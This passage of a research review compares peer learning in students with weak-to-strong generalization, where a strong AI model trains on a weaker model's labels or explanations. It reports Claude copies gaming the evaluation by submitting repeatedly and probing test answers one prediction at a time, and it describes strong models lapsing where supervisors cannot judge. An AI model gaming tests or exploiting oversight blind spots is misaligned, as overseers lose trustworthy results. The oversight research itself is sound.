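| Singh | Introductory physics students | 78% | 29% |
| Ghimire and Singh | Physics graduate students | 88% | 19% |
| *Using Unguided Peer Collaboration* | Physics teaching assistants | 93% | 72% |

The last column varies too widely for a single figure to summarize how often groups find an answer that none of their members had. The rate probably depends a lot on the questions. The graduate students already knew most of the material, and on more than half the questions every group included someone who was right. The questions that whole groups got wrong tended to have a tempting wrong answer.

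One such question asked when a loop of wire near a magnet would carry a current. Many students knew that moving the loop or the magnet produces a current, but not that collapsing the loop does too. Five groups had no member with the right answer, and all five stayed wrong. In four of them, at least one member had already chosen the answer that left out the collapsing loop when working alone, and the group settled on it.

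*Peer interaction facilitates co-construction of knowledge in quantum mechanics* (2023) reports that groups with no correct member generally did best on questions that about half of the students had got right alone. The students in these groups were probably already close to understanding the concept. *Analyzing learning during Peer Instruction dialogues* (Wood, Galloway and colleagues, 2014) analyses such conversations as a way of activating ideas students already have. Activating existing ideas is the nearest human equivalent of elicitation, and it would explain why discussion helped so little in groups whose members shared a misconception.

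### Two wrong rules and a calculator

Two people who are both wrong may do better if they are wrong in different ways. Suppose one student thinks that a decimal with more digits is always larger, and another thinks that a decimal with fewer digits is always larger. The first will say that 0.125 is larger than 0.3, and the second will say that 0.3 is larger than 0.45. Each will object to the other's mistake because their own rule gives the right answer in that case, so the two students have a reason to doubt both rules.

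*Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!* (Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner, 2000) reports on pairs of students in which at least one used a wrong strategy. In a preliminary study, seven pairs had members who used different wrong strategies, and in each of them at least one student came to reason correctly. In the four pairs where one student started out right, only one of the four wrong students improved. The three pairs who shared a wrong strategy didn't change. Schwarz and colleagues then confirmed the benefit of pairing students with different wrong strategies in a study of 72 low-achieving students in grades 10 and 11.

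Surprisingly, a partner with a different mistake helped more than a partner who was right, though the preliminary study was tiny. This may be because a student can accept a correct answer without examining their own rule, whereas two students with conflicting wrong answers have to argue. In a detailed case study of one pair, the students changed their minds by disagreeing, challenging each other, conceding points and testing their ideas on a calculator.

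The calculator may have been essential. Arguing can show two wrong students that at least one of them is mistaken, but it can't show them the right answer. Singh's physics students had no way to check their answers, and pairs with different wrong answers found the right one only slightly more often than pairs with the same wrong answer (31 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent).

So a partner who is wrong can still help by exposing an error, if the learner can find out whose error it is. The students with the calculator might have found their mistakes alone, but they would have needed some other reason to look for them.

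### Abler children who took up a worse rule

Followers of the psychologist Jean Piaget expected arguments between children to improve their thinking, and expected the child with the better understanding to keep it. Many of their experiments supported this. In these experiments, one child in each pair knew, for example, that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount, and the other didn't. The child who didn't know usually learned, and their partner rarely got worse.

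Tudge (1992), in *Processes and consequences of peer collaboration*, pointed out that these experiments couldn't separate being right from being confident, because children who understand that the amount stays the same are also very sure of it. Tudge chose a task in which a child could have the better understanding and still be unsure.

The children, aged 5 to 9, predicted which way a balance beam would tip when weights hung at different distances from the middle. Tudge sorted their reasoning into rules numbered 0 to 6. Under Rule 2, a child looks only at which side has more weights. Under Rule 4, the child also considers distance, but only when both sides have the same number of weights. Under Rule 5, the child knows that distance matters even when the numbers differ, but has to guess how number and distance combine. Rule 6, which none of the children used, is to multiply weight by distance.

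Tudge tested 162 children, left out nine who had no idea how the beam worked, and had the rest work through more problems alone or with a classmate. Some partners used the same rule and others were one or two rules apart. Partners whose predictions differed had to explain their reasons and agree on one. Wooden blocks held the beam still throughout, so the children never found out who was right. Tudge tested them individually a few days later and again at least four weeks after that.

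| Position in the pair | Average rule before | Average rule at the last test |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Same rule as partner | 3.16 | 2.79 |
| Less able than partner | 2.42 | 3.11 |
| More able than partner | 4.29 | 3.65 |

The less able children improved and the more able ones got worse, by about the same amount. In both groups, only children who had accepted their partner's reasoning changed. Nine of the more able children accepted it and fell by an average of 1.33 rules, while the eight who didn't stayed at about the same level. The children evidently adopted each other's explanations, but they couldn't reliably tell a better explanation from a worse one.

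Some of the decline may be a statistical artefact. Children who do unusually well on a first test have often been a little lucky, so they tend to score lower the next time whatever happens in between. Half of the eight children who began at Rule 5 and worked alone also got worse. When Tudge left out the children who started at the highest and lowest rules, the abler partners' decline was still significant at the first retest but not at the last, when only nine abler children remained.

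Luck doesn't fully explain these declines, though. Eight children who used Rule 4 worked alone, and none of them got worse. But when a child at Rule 4 worked with a child at Rule 2, the abler child got worse in seven of the twelve pairs.

Confidence could explain why some pairs did better than others. Rules 2 and 4 always give a definite prediction, while children using Rules 1, 3 and 5 sometimes have to guess. In the six pairs where the abler child had a definite rule and the other child sometimes guessed, every less able child improved and no abler child got worse. In the twelve pairs where the abler child sometimes guessed and the partner had a definite rule, five of the abler children got worse. Tudge suggests that children trust a rule more if it always gives an answer, even if it is a worse rule.

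A definite rule didn't protect the more able child if the partner had one too, as the pairs at Rules 4 and 2 show. The outcome seems to depend on how sure each child is compared with the other. Tudge inferred confidence from the type of rule and didn't measure it, so this explanation is a likely guess.

It also mattered that the children couldn't see the beam move. Tudge, Winterhoff and Hogan (1996), in *The Cognitive Consequences of Collaborative Problem Solving with and without Feedback*, repeated the task with 180 children and let two-thirds of them see what the beam did. Those children improved significantly more than the others, and they improved no more with a partner than alone. A partner helped only when the children couldn't see the result, and mostly when the partner reasoned at a higher level and the two reached a shared understanding. Tudge also mentions an earlier experiment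 in which children who received feedback showed no sign of getting worse.

Feedback doesn't always help learners who are already ahead. Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) taught 101 children a strategy for solving mathematics problems and then gave some of them the correct answers, immediately or at the end. These children did worse than those who got no feedback. Partners can settle an argument by checking their answers, but feedback may also distract a learner who already has a sound method.

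### Strong students with weak partners

Singh's experiment gives a more encouraging result for older learners. Ten students who had scored at least 70 per cent on a test taken alone chose partners who had scored 50 per cent or less. Two weeks after working in pairs, the students took the test alone again. The table compares these ten with strong students who had other partners or none.

| Strong students | First test alone | Second test alone |
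|---|---|---|
| With a weak partner | 75% | 85% |
| With a middling partner | 77% | 86% |
| With a strong partner | 78% | 88% |
| No partner | 73% | 77% |

Strong students gained about ten points with either a weak or a strong partner, but only four without a partner. Of all these experiments, this result comes closest to showing that a weak partner can help a strong learner. But the strong students probably did much of the explaining, and could have learned from that rather than from their partner. The weak partners gained more, rising from 43 to 64 per cent.

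A weak partner may also have known some answers that the strong student didn't. Someone who scores 43 per cent gets about 14 of the 32 questions right, and a student who scores 75 per cent gets 8 wrong. If the weak partner got any of those 8 right, the strong student could have learned the answers directly. Singh's results don't distinguish this from the effects of reasoning through the questions again or of learning by teaching. The students also chose their own partners, and those without partners came from other courses.

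Discussion sometimes led these students to wrong answers too. When only one partner had been right working alone, the pair chose a wrong answer 22 per cent of the time. Singh suggests that a dominant partner can win the argument, or that a student with the right answer may not be sure enough to defend it. Unlike the children with the balance beam, the physics students had two weeks to study for an exam on the same material, so they could have corrected some of the mistakes they picked up from a partner.

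A better test would give strong students written comments from a weaker student, from an equally strong one or from nobody, and give every group the same time to revise. The strong students wouldn't explain anything to anyone, and researchers would later test them alone. Neither Singh nor Tudge ran such a test. In both experiments the partners talked as equals, so the weaker one never had the job of teaching. Their results for abler learners also come from very few people. In Singh's experiment, ten strong students worked with weak partners and improved their scores. Tudge's main analysis included 17 abler children at the last test, and their reasoning got worse.

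## Why can a strong model outperform the weaker model that labels its training data?

A strong model can outperform its weak supervisor because it copies only some of the supervisor's mistakes. Training pushes it towards all of the supervisor's answers, right and wrong. But because of its earlier training, the strong model can usually learn the task more easily than it can learn a smaller model's peculiar mistakes. The gain therefore depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes, since the strong model copies some kinds almost perfectly.

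### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used a series of OpenAI models built in the same way as GPT-4. The largest model's main training took about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest's, and none of the models had yet been fine-tuned.

For the language tasks, the researchers turned 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets into yes-or-no questions. Reward modelling means predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Developers use such predictions to decide which outputs to reward in reinforcement learning, so this task is the closest to how they align chatbots in practice.

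The small model labelled the language tasks with probabilities, such as a 70 per cent chance of "yes". In chess, it labelled each of 50,000 puzzles with a single move.

| Task | Share of the performance gap recovered | With a larger strong model | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest strong models | Share rises | Rewarding the strong model's confidence |
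| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Share falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the text of the replies |

The reward modelling result is the most worrying, and Burns and colleagues conclude that today's training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models. In chess, a strong model with a much weaker supervisor sometimes did worse than the same model without fine-tuning, so the labels had made it play below its ability.

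Results on chess puzzles improved when the researchers bridged the gap between the weak and strong models in several small steps. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next. The same procedure helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. *Trust Functions* later combined such a chain with its filter for unreliable labels and reported that the improvements accumulated from one round to the next.

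On the language tasks, the best method was to let the strong model stick to its own answer when it was confident. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weak label is the target that the model moves towards. Here, the target is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × strong model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, while the strong model currently gives it 0.1, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest models, the target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15. The supervisor's label alone would pull the strong model towards "yes", but the mixture keeps it close to "no". Burns and colleagues call this an auxiliary confidence loss. With it, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent for the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model. It made smaller strong models slightly worse,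 presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, repeated the language experiments with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion. The larger model outperformed its supervisor on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which is only weak evidence that it helps on a typical dataset. This is consistent with OpenAI's experiments, where the method also made little difference at that size.

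Burns and colleagues explain these gains by arguing that the supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows". To test how easily they could find the right answers inside the model, they used correct labels to train a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. The probe was right 72 per cent of the time on the original model and 78 per cent after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent accuracy. Training on the weak labels made the right answers easier to read off, even though many of those labels were wrong.

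An experiment with images partly answers the objection that these models had already read people's solutions to similar problems. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs for a newer model that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6 per cent of the time. The newer model scored 64.2 per cent after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 per cent after training on correct ones, so training on AlexNet's labels recovered about 42 per cent of the gap between 56.6 and 74.9.

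### Mistakes the strong model can't represent

Elicitation explains where the better answers come from, but not why training on wrong labels doesn't replace them. Suppose the true relation between two quantities is a straight line, and the supervisor's estimates zigzag around a line that is slightly too steep. A strong model that can represent only straight lines trains on these estimates and learns the line that fits them best. The model inherits the extra steepness but not the zigzag, which a straight line can't reproduce.

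Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, define a strong model as one that starts with a better representation of the data. By this definition, a model can be strong even if it can only combine the features of that representation linearly. Similarly, someone who speaks Spanish and French can learn Italian by combining things they already know, and they have more to combine than someone who speaks only English. With a good representation, a simple combination of features gives the right answer, but there may be no simple combination that reproduces the weaker model's mistakes, so the strong model may be unable to learn them.

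They prove a result about squared error, the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the correct values. The misfit is the average squared difference between the strong model's predictions after training and the supervisor's labels. Under certain assumptions:

strong model's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.25, and the strong model cannot represent 0.16 of it. After training, the strong model still differs from the labels by 0.16, and its own error is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. In the straight-line example, the zigzag would account for 0.16 and the extra steepness for 0.09.

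The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. Everything the strong model could learn can be pictured as points on a flat surface. The truth is one of these points, and the supervisor is a point above the surface. Training moves the strong model to the point on the surface closest to the supervisor, which is directly below it. The truth, the supervisor and the trained model then form a right-angled triangle, and the squared errors are the squared lengths of its sides. In the example, the supervisor is 0.5 from the truth and the strong model is 0.4 from the supervisor. Since 0.5² = 0.4² + 0.3², the strong model is 0.3 from the truth.

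The surface doesn't have to be flat, as long as the set of things the strong model can learn is convex, which means that the average of any two of them is also in the set. The angle at the strong model's point is then at least a right angle, so the strong model's error is at most 0.09.

The result also assumes that the strong model can represent the true answer exactly and that it finds the best possible fit to unlimited labels. When Charikar and colleagues relax these two assumptions, they add error terms to the bound. Halving the terms that come from having a limited number of labels takes about 16 times as many labels. Convexity holds when developers train only the last layer of a network, but generally not when they fine-tune all of it, as in OpenAI's main experiments. In Charikar and colleagues' tests on artificial and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

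*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression with many variables. The strong model inherits the supervisor's error one for one in the parts of the task it learns, and suppresses that error elsewhere. But the supervisor's blind spots limit how well the strong model can do. If the supervisor can't represent part of the right answer, the strong model discards information it could have used, because using it would make its predictions fit the labels worse.

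Large language models can learn many of a smaller model's mistakes, so it matters how long training lasts. When the gap between the two models was large, Burns and colleagues often saw the strong model's accuracy rise and then fall before it had gone through the data once. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's errors later. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers.

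### A less accurate supervisor can be more useful

If a strong model filters out some errors and keeps others, a supervisor's accuracy isn't enough to predict how useful its labels will be. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example of two situations in which supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The strong model's error is 3 in the first situation and 6 in the second, which is worse than its supervisors' error.

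For example, a supervisor's error might have one part of size 4 and another of size 1, for a total of 5, while the strong model would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. If the strong model can't represent the larger part, it inherits only the smaller one, and its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can't represent the smaller part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. Charikar and colleagues' guarantee of improvement doesn't apply here because the strong model can't represent the truth exactly.

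Li and Cai also show that unlabelled data isn't always enough to tell which supervisor is better. They construct two cases that differ only in the true answers. Each supervisor makes the same predictions in both cases, and the strong model trained on its labels is also the same. In one case, the strong model trained on the first supervisor's labels has an error 1 point higher than the supervisor's, and in the other its error is 3 points lower. For the second supervisor, the results are reversed. A developer couldn't tell which case they were in by comparing the models with each other.

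A developer can use a few correct labels to choose between supervisors. The number needed depends mainly on how many supervisors there are and how noisy the correct labels are, and much less on how complex the strong model is. This is encouraging for oversight, because experts might be able to check a few hundred cases carefully even if they could never label a whole training set.

The proofs cover squared error and linear strong models, and all the experiments use artificial data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the strong model was 0.70 when the errors had no structure, but only 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often a supervisor's accuracy and its value differ in this way in practice.

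Some evidence from real language models comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, they measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on about 81 per cent of questions by chance. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, the strong model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor by this measure. The researchers suggest that the supervisor sometimes knows things the strong model doesn't, so its labels may pass on some new knowledge as well as draw out what the strong model already knew.

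This resembles the finding that pairs of students with different wrong strategies improved, while pairs with the same wrong strategy did not. But those students argued with each other and checked their answers on a calculator. The models only train on labels, so the similar results probably have different causes.

### What earlier training contributes

If weak labels mainly elicit knowledge, they should be much less useful to a model that hasn't learned much yet. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B saved at different stages of pre-training, the main part of a model's training. For each version, they trained a final layer on labels from a model of about 1 billion parameters that judged which replies were more helpful or harmless.

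The earliest versions, roughly the first 15 in Pythia's case, did no better than their supervisor. Later versions overtook the supervisor, but their scores then levelled off and fluctuated as pre-training continued. Yao and colleagues attribute this limit to errors in the weak labels. The versions that gained most from weak labels tended to be those in which a linear probe could most easily find the right answer. How easily a probe could find it predicted success better than the usual measure of progress in pre-training.

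One mathematical model suggests why pre-training matters. An AI model that starts from random settings can fail to learn a hard task even with correct labels, because the useful signal in each example is too small compared with the noise. Pre-training can bring the AI model close enough to the right answer that the signal outweighs the noise, even when the labels contain errors. The AI model then stops improving at some distance from the right answer, which depends on the supervisor's bias. The mathematical model represents pre-training by a simple statistical method for finding the main pattern in data, so it leaves out most of what happens when a language model learns from text.

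Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a small neural network that needs a particular feature for its task. The feature is a direction in a space with very many dimensions. Pre-training has only narrowed the search to a much smaller subspace, and the weak labels help the network find the direction within it. The number of examples needed grows with the number of dimensions in the subspace to the power of 1.5, and hardly depends on the size of the original space. If pre-training had cut 10,000 dimensions to 100, the network would need 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, leaving aside constants and smaller factors.

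They also prove that the network keeps features it had learned for other tasks, while standard fine-tuning can erase those that resemble the new one. This advantage probably comes from two differences in training, not from weak labels being less likely than correct ones to erase features. In the proof, the weakly supervised network trains on examples drawn mostly from the relevant subspace and transforms the labels before using them, while standard fine-tuning does neither.

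### What Claude's methods did with the weak labels

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) tests how far researchers can push elicitation by having copies of Claude Opus 4.6 search for better methods. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. The human researchers had scored 0.23 by tuning four earlier methods, and the copies of Claude scored 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

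Most of the successful methods used the strong model's own knowledge to decide which labels to trust. The best one the report describes in detail scored 0.93. It looked for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that seemed to separate better replies from worse ones, and gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the weak label. It then adjusted the model to give confident answers that didn't depend on the order of the two replies. A model that prefers whichever reply comes first fails this test, which requires no correct labels.

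A second method, which scored 0.78, prompted the strong model to pick the better reply, using several phrasings of the question and showing the replies in both orders. It estimated how likely the supervisor was to be wrong on each kind of example, then combined the two models' answers into a corrected label. Training on these labels improved the strong model's answers, so the method repeated the correction. A third method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the strong model grouped similar replies.

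The score of 0.97 overstates how well the methods would do on new data. The copies of Claude could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. They used tricks that Wen and colleagues had not predicted. Some trained many versions of a model and kept whichever scored best, and some worked out correct test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

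Results on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic reports that the top method recovered 0.94 of the gap in checking maths answers and 0.47 in checking code. The second method it tried recovered 0.75 in maths but made performance worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse for code than for maths.

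The production test failed in a similar way. The researchers used the label-correcting method that had scored 0.78 to train Claude Sonnet 4 to judge how helpful replies were. Anthropic's summary calls this method the most effective, but several others had scored higher. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. When they made the model choose between two replies by answering with a single letter, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what it knew, and they hadn't tried letting it reason before choosing.

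The study shows that better methods can recover much more of the gap for one pair of small models, but it doesn't show that they work for the models developers release. A method that relies on the strong model to correct its supervisor needs a way to find out what the strong model has learned, and a way that works for one model may not work for another.

### Mistakes the strong model copies

Weak-to-strong training works badly when the supervisor's mistakes are easy to predict. Burns and colleagues made them as easy to predict as possible by adding a sentence to each question with the supervisor's verdict on whether the answer was correct. The strong model could then match every label by reading that sentence. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

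They also compared equally accurate sets of labels with different kinds of mistakes. When the mistakes were random, the strong model learned the task and largely ignored them. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, it quickly learned that rule too. A supervisor that is wrong on one question in five could therefore do little harm or a great deal, depending on which questions it gets wrong.

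Copying the supervisor's errors is a particular problem if the supervisor is a person. Larger models in OpenAI's experiments copied fewer of their supervisor's errors, but they had never been trained to imitate small language models. Language models are trained on enormous amounts of human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. A model trained on human judgements might learn to predict those judgements, including the mistakes, even when it could have given a better answer. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

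Bias in the data can have a similar effect. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) examines cases where an irrelevant feature, such as a person's demographic group, tends to go with a certain answer in the supervisor's training data, in the examples it labels, or in both. It identifies conditions in which weak-to-strong training fails and proposes a remedy. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that when supervisors label examples unlike those they learned from, the strong model often does worse than they do. Their method uses several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each one. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and beat other methods by over 30 per cent on unfamiliar data.

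Using several supervisors helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the errors of leading models become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. A judge that shares a model's misconceptions will accept its wrong answers, and training on those verdicts would reinforce those errors.

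A strong model may also behave well only where the supervisor can tell good behavior from bad. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained models to be harmless while a second goal, such as being helpful, conflicted with that one. In almost all their experiments, some of the strong model's lapses were on cases that it understood and the supervisor did not. Such lapses became more common as the gap between the models grew, and training through an intermediate model helped somewhat. Yang and colleagues call these lapses deception, but the models needn't have intended to deceive anyone. A supervisor gives the least guidance where it is unsure, so a competing goal would have more influence there. Lapses that arose this way would be just as hard for the supervisor to catch as deliberate ones.

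All of these failures can go unnoticed if nobody has reliable answers to check against. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model has generalised as its developers hoped, they have to verify this with something better than the supervision it trained on.

### Learning from answers without reasons

Labels without explanations would be a poor way to teach a person. The physics students who improved in pairs talked through the problems, and the children at the balance beam changed their rules only when they accepted a partner's reasoning. A weak supervisor's label comes without reasons and doesn't change in response to anything the strong model does. In chess, the training data includes the supervisor's move, but not why a good move is good or what confusion led to a bad one.

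A strong model can outperform the weaker model that labels its training data because it already has much of the ability the task requires and sees thousands of labels. Together, the labels show which task the model should do, so no single label has to be convincing. Mistakes in the labels have little lasting effect if they follow no pattern the model can easily learn. A student who hears one wrong answer from a classmate doesn't have thousands of other answers to compare it with, and has to judge it by the classmate's reasons.

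## Do a weaker model's explanations help a stronger model?

A weaker model's explanations can help a stronger model, but most of the clear gains come from experiments in which someone with the right answers chose which explanations to use. When stronger models relied on all of a weaker model's explanations, they got worse. Training on a weaker model's written reasoning has produced the largest improvements, and the weaker model's comments on the stronger model's attempts have also helped. Nobody has yet shown how much of either benefit comes from what the weaker model wrote.

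In any such experiment, it is worth checking whether researchers used ground truth to filter the weak model's words, because then some of the supervision came from the correct answers. There should also be a comparison with bare labels or with text that has no useful content, because a model may improve just from extra training or a second attempt. Finally, it matters whether the words gave the strong model new information or only prompted it to use what it already knew, as when someone who knows nothing about a subject improves an answer by asking "Are you sure?"

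### A smaller model explains and a larger one answers

Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, ran a simple version of the experiment with models that are now old and small. They mostly used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts to answer. One question asks whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The student model normally wrote its own explanation before answering, but when the teacher model intervened, the student read the teacher's explanation instead. The teacher's explanations gave relevant facts, such as that strawberries grow close to the ground, but not the answer.

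Using their own explanations, the larger model, Flan-T5-XL, answered 68.1 per cent of the questions correctly and the smaller one, Flan-T5-Large, answered 58.5 per cent correctly. The table shows the larger model's accuracy when the smaller one explained some or all of the questions, with three different ways of choosing which ones.

| Share of questions explained by the smaller model | Chosen at random | Chosen by expected utility | Chosen by true utility |
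|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| 20% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 79.9% |
| 40% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 80.9% |
| 60% | 64.0% | 72.6% | 80.6% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 69.0% | 78.2% |
| All | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |

When the teacher explained randomly chosen questions, the student's score fell with each increase in the share explained. Other pairs of models showed the same pattern. LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6 to 69.1 per cent when it was given LLaMA-7B's explanations. On an easier set of common-sense questions, Flan-T5-XL fell from 92.4 to 85.2 per cent, close to its teacher's score of 84.8.

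Large models can benefit from explanations written by others if the explanations are good enough. Flan-T5-XL's accuracy on StrategyQA rose to 87.8 per cent with explanations written by humans. The larger model's answers evidently depended on the explanations it was given, and it did worse when a smaller model had written them.

In the experiment, the teacher's explanation also replaced the one the student would have written. A student that could read both might have lost less. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) found that explanations of logical steps helped smaller, older language models but made large ones less accurate. It suggests a similar reason, that the explanations may have clashed with the way the large models already reasoned.

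### Choosing when to step in

Saha and colleagues then let the teacher choose which questions to explain, by estimating how much each explanation would help:

expected utility = student's predicted confidence in the right answer with the teacher's explanation − its predicted confidence with its own explanation

Confidence is the probability the student gives to an answer. To predict it, the teacher sees a few examples of how the student answered with each kind of explanation, then imitates the student on a new question. Suppose the teacher predicts that the student would give the right answer a probability of 0.3 after the student's own explanation and 0.7 after the teacher's. The expected utility is the difference, 0.4, so this question ranks high. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.6, the expected utility would be −0.3, and the teacher should not explain.

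With this rule, the smaller model raised the larger one's score from 68.1 to 72.6 per cent by explaining 60 per cent of the questions. The gain is modest, since scores typically varied by two or three points between repeated runs. But without the rule, the explanations had lowered the larger model's score, and the rule did not change how the smaller model wrote them.

True utility uses the student's actual confidence instead of a prediction, so it shows what a nearly perfect choice could achieve. The best score was 80.9 per cent, which implies that the smaller model's explanations corrected about 13 answers in every 100. They must also have made about 19 right answers wrong, because using all of them lowered the score to 61.9. The explanations therefore reversed about 40 per cent of the larger model's wrong answers and 28 per cent of its right ones. The higher rate for wrong answers may mean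 that the explanations contained some useful information, but a model is probably also easier to sway on questions it gets wrong, because it is less sure of them.

Both rules depend on ground truth, because the teacher can't calculate the student's confidence in the right answer without knowing which answer is right. Knowing the answer is a great advantage on yes-or-no questions. Even if the explanations were nonsense that changed the student's answers at random, someone with the answer key could improve its score by using the explanations only when they happened to correct a mistake.

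Saha and colleagues also tried the rule without an answer key, by having the teacher treat its own answers as correct, but they only used teachers stronger than their students. When Flan-T5-XL taught the smaller model and explained a fifth of the questions, the student scored 62.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent when the teacher had the answer key and 60.4 per cent when it chose which questions to explain at random. A weaker teacher would probably do worse, because whenever it was wrong and the student was right, the rule would favour explanations that switched the student to the wrong answer.

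The same rule can do harm if the teacher reverses the ranking and explains the questions where its help is likely to be worst. In one test of this, the student's accuracy fell from 58.5 to 50.8 per cent, about what it would get by guessing. The teacher used its ordinary explanations, not deliberately false ones, and did harm only by choosing when to give them. In a separate test, the researchers prompted the teacher with false examples, such as that strawberries grow high up in trees. The student scored about two points lower than with honest explanations, but still higher than with no help. The teacher was the stronger model in both tests, so they don't show how easily a weak model could deliberately mislead a strong one.

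### Solved examples in the prompt

A weak model can also explain a few solved examples, which the strong model reads before answering new questions by itself. Researchers can easily compare explanations with labels by showing the strong model the same examples without the reasoning.

In *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2023), Zhao, Yao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 five solved medical exam questions, along with explanations of the answers written by various models. All but one of these models were much smaller than GPT-3.5 or generally weaker.

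| Who explained the examples | GPT-3.5's accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5% |
| Human experts | 55.6% |
| Llama2-13B | 56.9% |
| Phi3-mini | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5 itself | 57.5% |

Zhao and colleagues give two different scores, 41.1 and 52.1 per cent, for GPT-3.5 with answers but no explanations, apparently on the same test. If the lower score is right, even the worst explanations raised the score by ten points. If the higher one is right, Llama2-7B's explanations were no better than bare answers, and the most any weaker model added was five points.

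GPT-3.5 probably didn't learn much medicine from the explanations. It scored 59.4 per cent when given its own explanations of randomly chosen wrong answers as examples, and 59.6 per cent when given its own explanations of the right answers. The examples seem to have shown it how to approach a question, and a mistaken example could do that almost as well.

Explanations also worked better when they resembled the ones the student would have written. Zhao and colleagues used this in Teach-Back, which fine-tunes the teacher on the student's own explanations before it teaches. Mistral-7B then taught GPT-3.5 better than human experts did, by about five points. Because the weaker model improved by learning to write like its student, the gain is little evidence that it had useful knowledge of its own.

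The content of an explanation still matters. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl et al., 2026) compared explanations from people, from the model itself and from another model across six benchmarks. Explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks, but results in mathematics were mixed. The researchers then attached explanations to the wrong examples or took them from a different dataset, so a common-sense question might come with reasoning about an unrelated pair of sentences. Models did worse with these than with matching explanations, but their accuracy didn't collapse.

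### Reasoning traces as training data

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models write one reasoning trace (a chain of thought and its final answer) for each of a set of competition-style maths problems. They then fine-tuned larger models to imitate the traces. All the models were from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter student on MATH, a test of high-school competition problems.

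| What the 7B student trained on | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 60.2% |
| All traces from a 0.5B teacher, which scored 32.2% | 52.0% |
| The same teacher's traces with right answers | 69.2% |
| All traces from a 1.5B teacher, which scored 59.0% | 71.2% |
| The same teacher's traces with wrong answers | 70.2% |
| The same teacher's traces with right answers | 79.0% |
| No traces, but reinforcement learning | 80.2% |

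In the best result, a student trained on traces from a teacher that scored 59.0 per cent improved from 60.2 to 79.0 per cent. This was almost as good as with reinforcement learning, which took about 25 times as long. However, the result required ground truth to remove the traces that ended in a wrong answer. Filtering added 8 points with the better teacher and 17 with the worse one, whose unfiltered traces made the student less accurate than before training.

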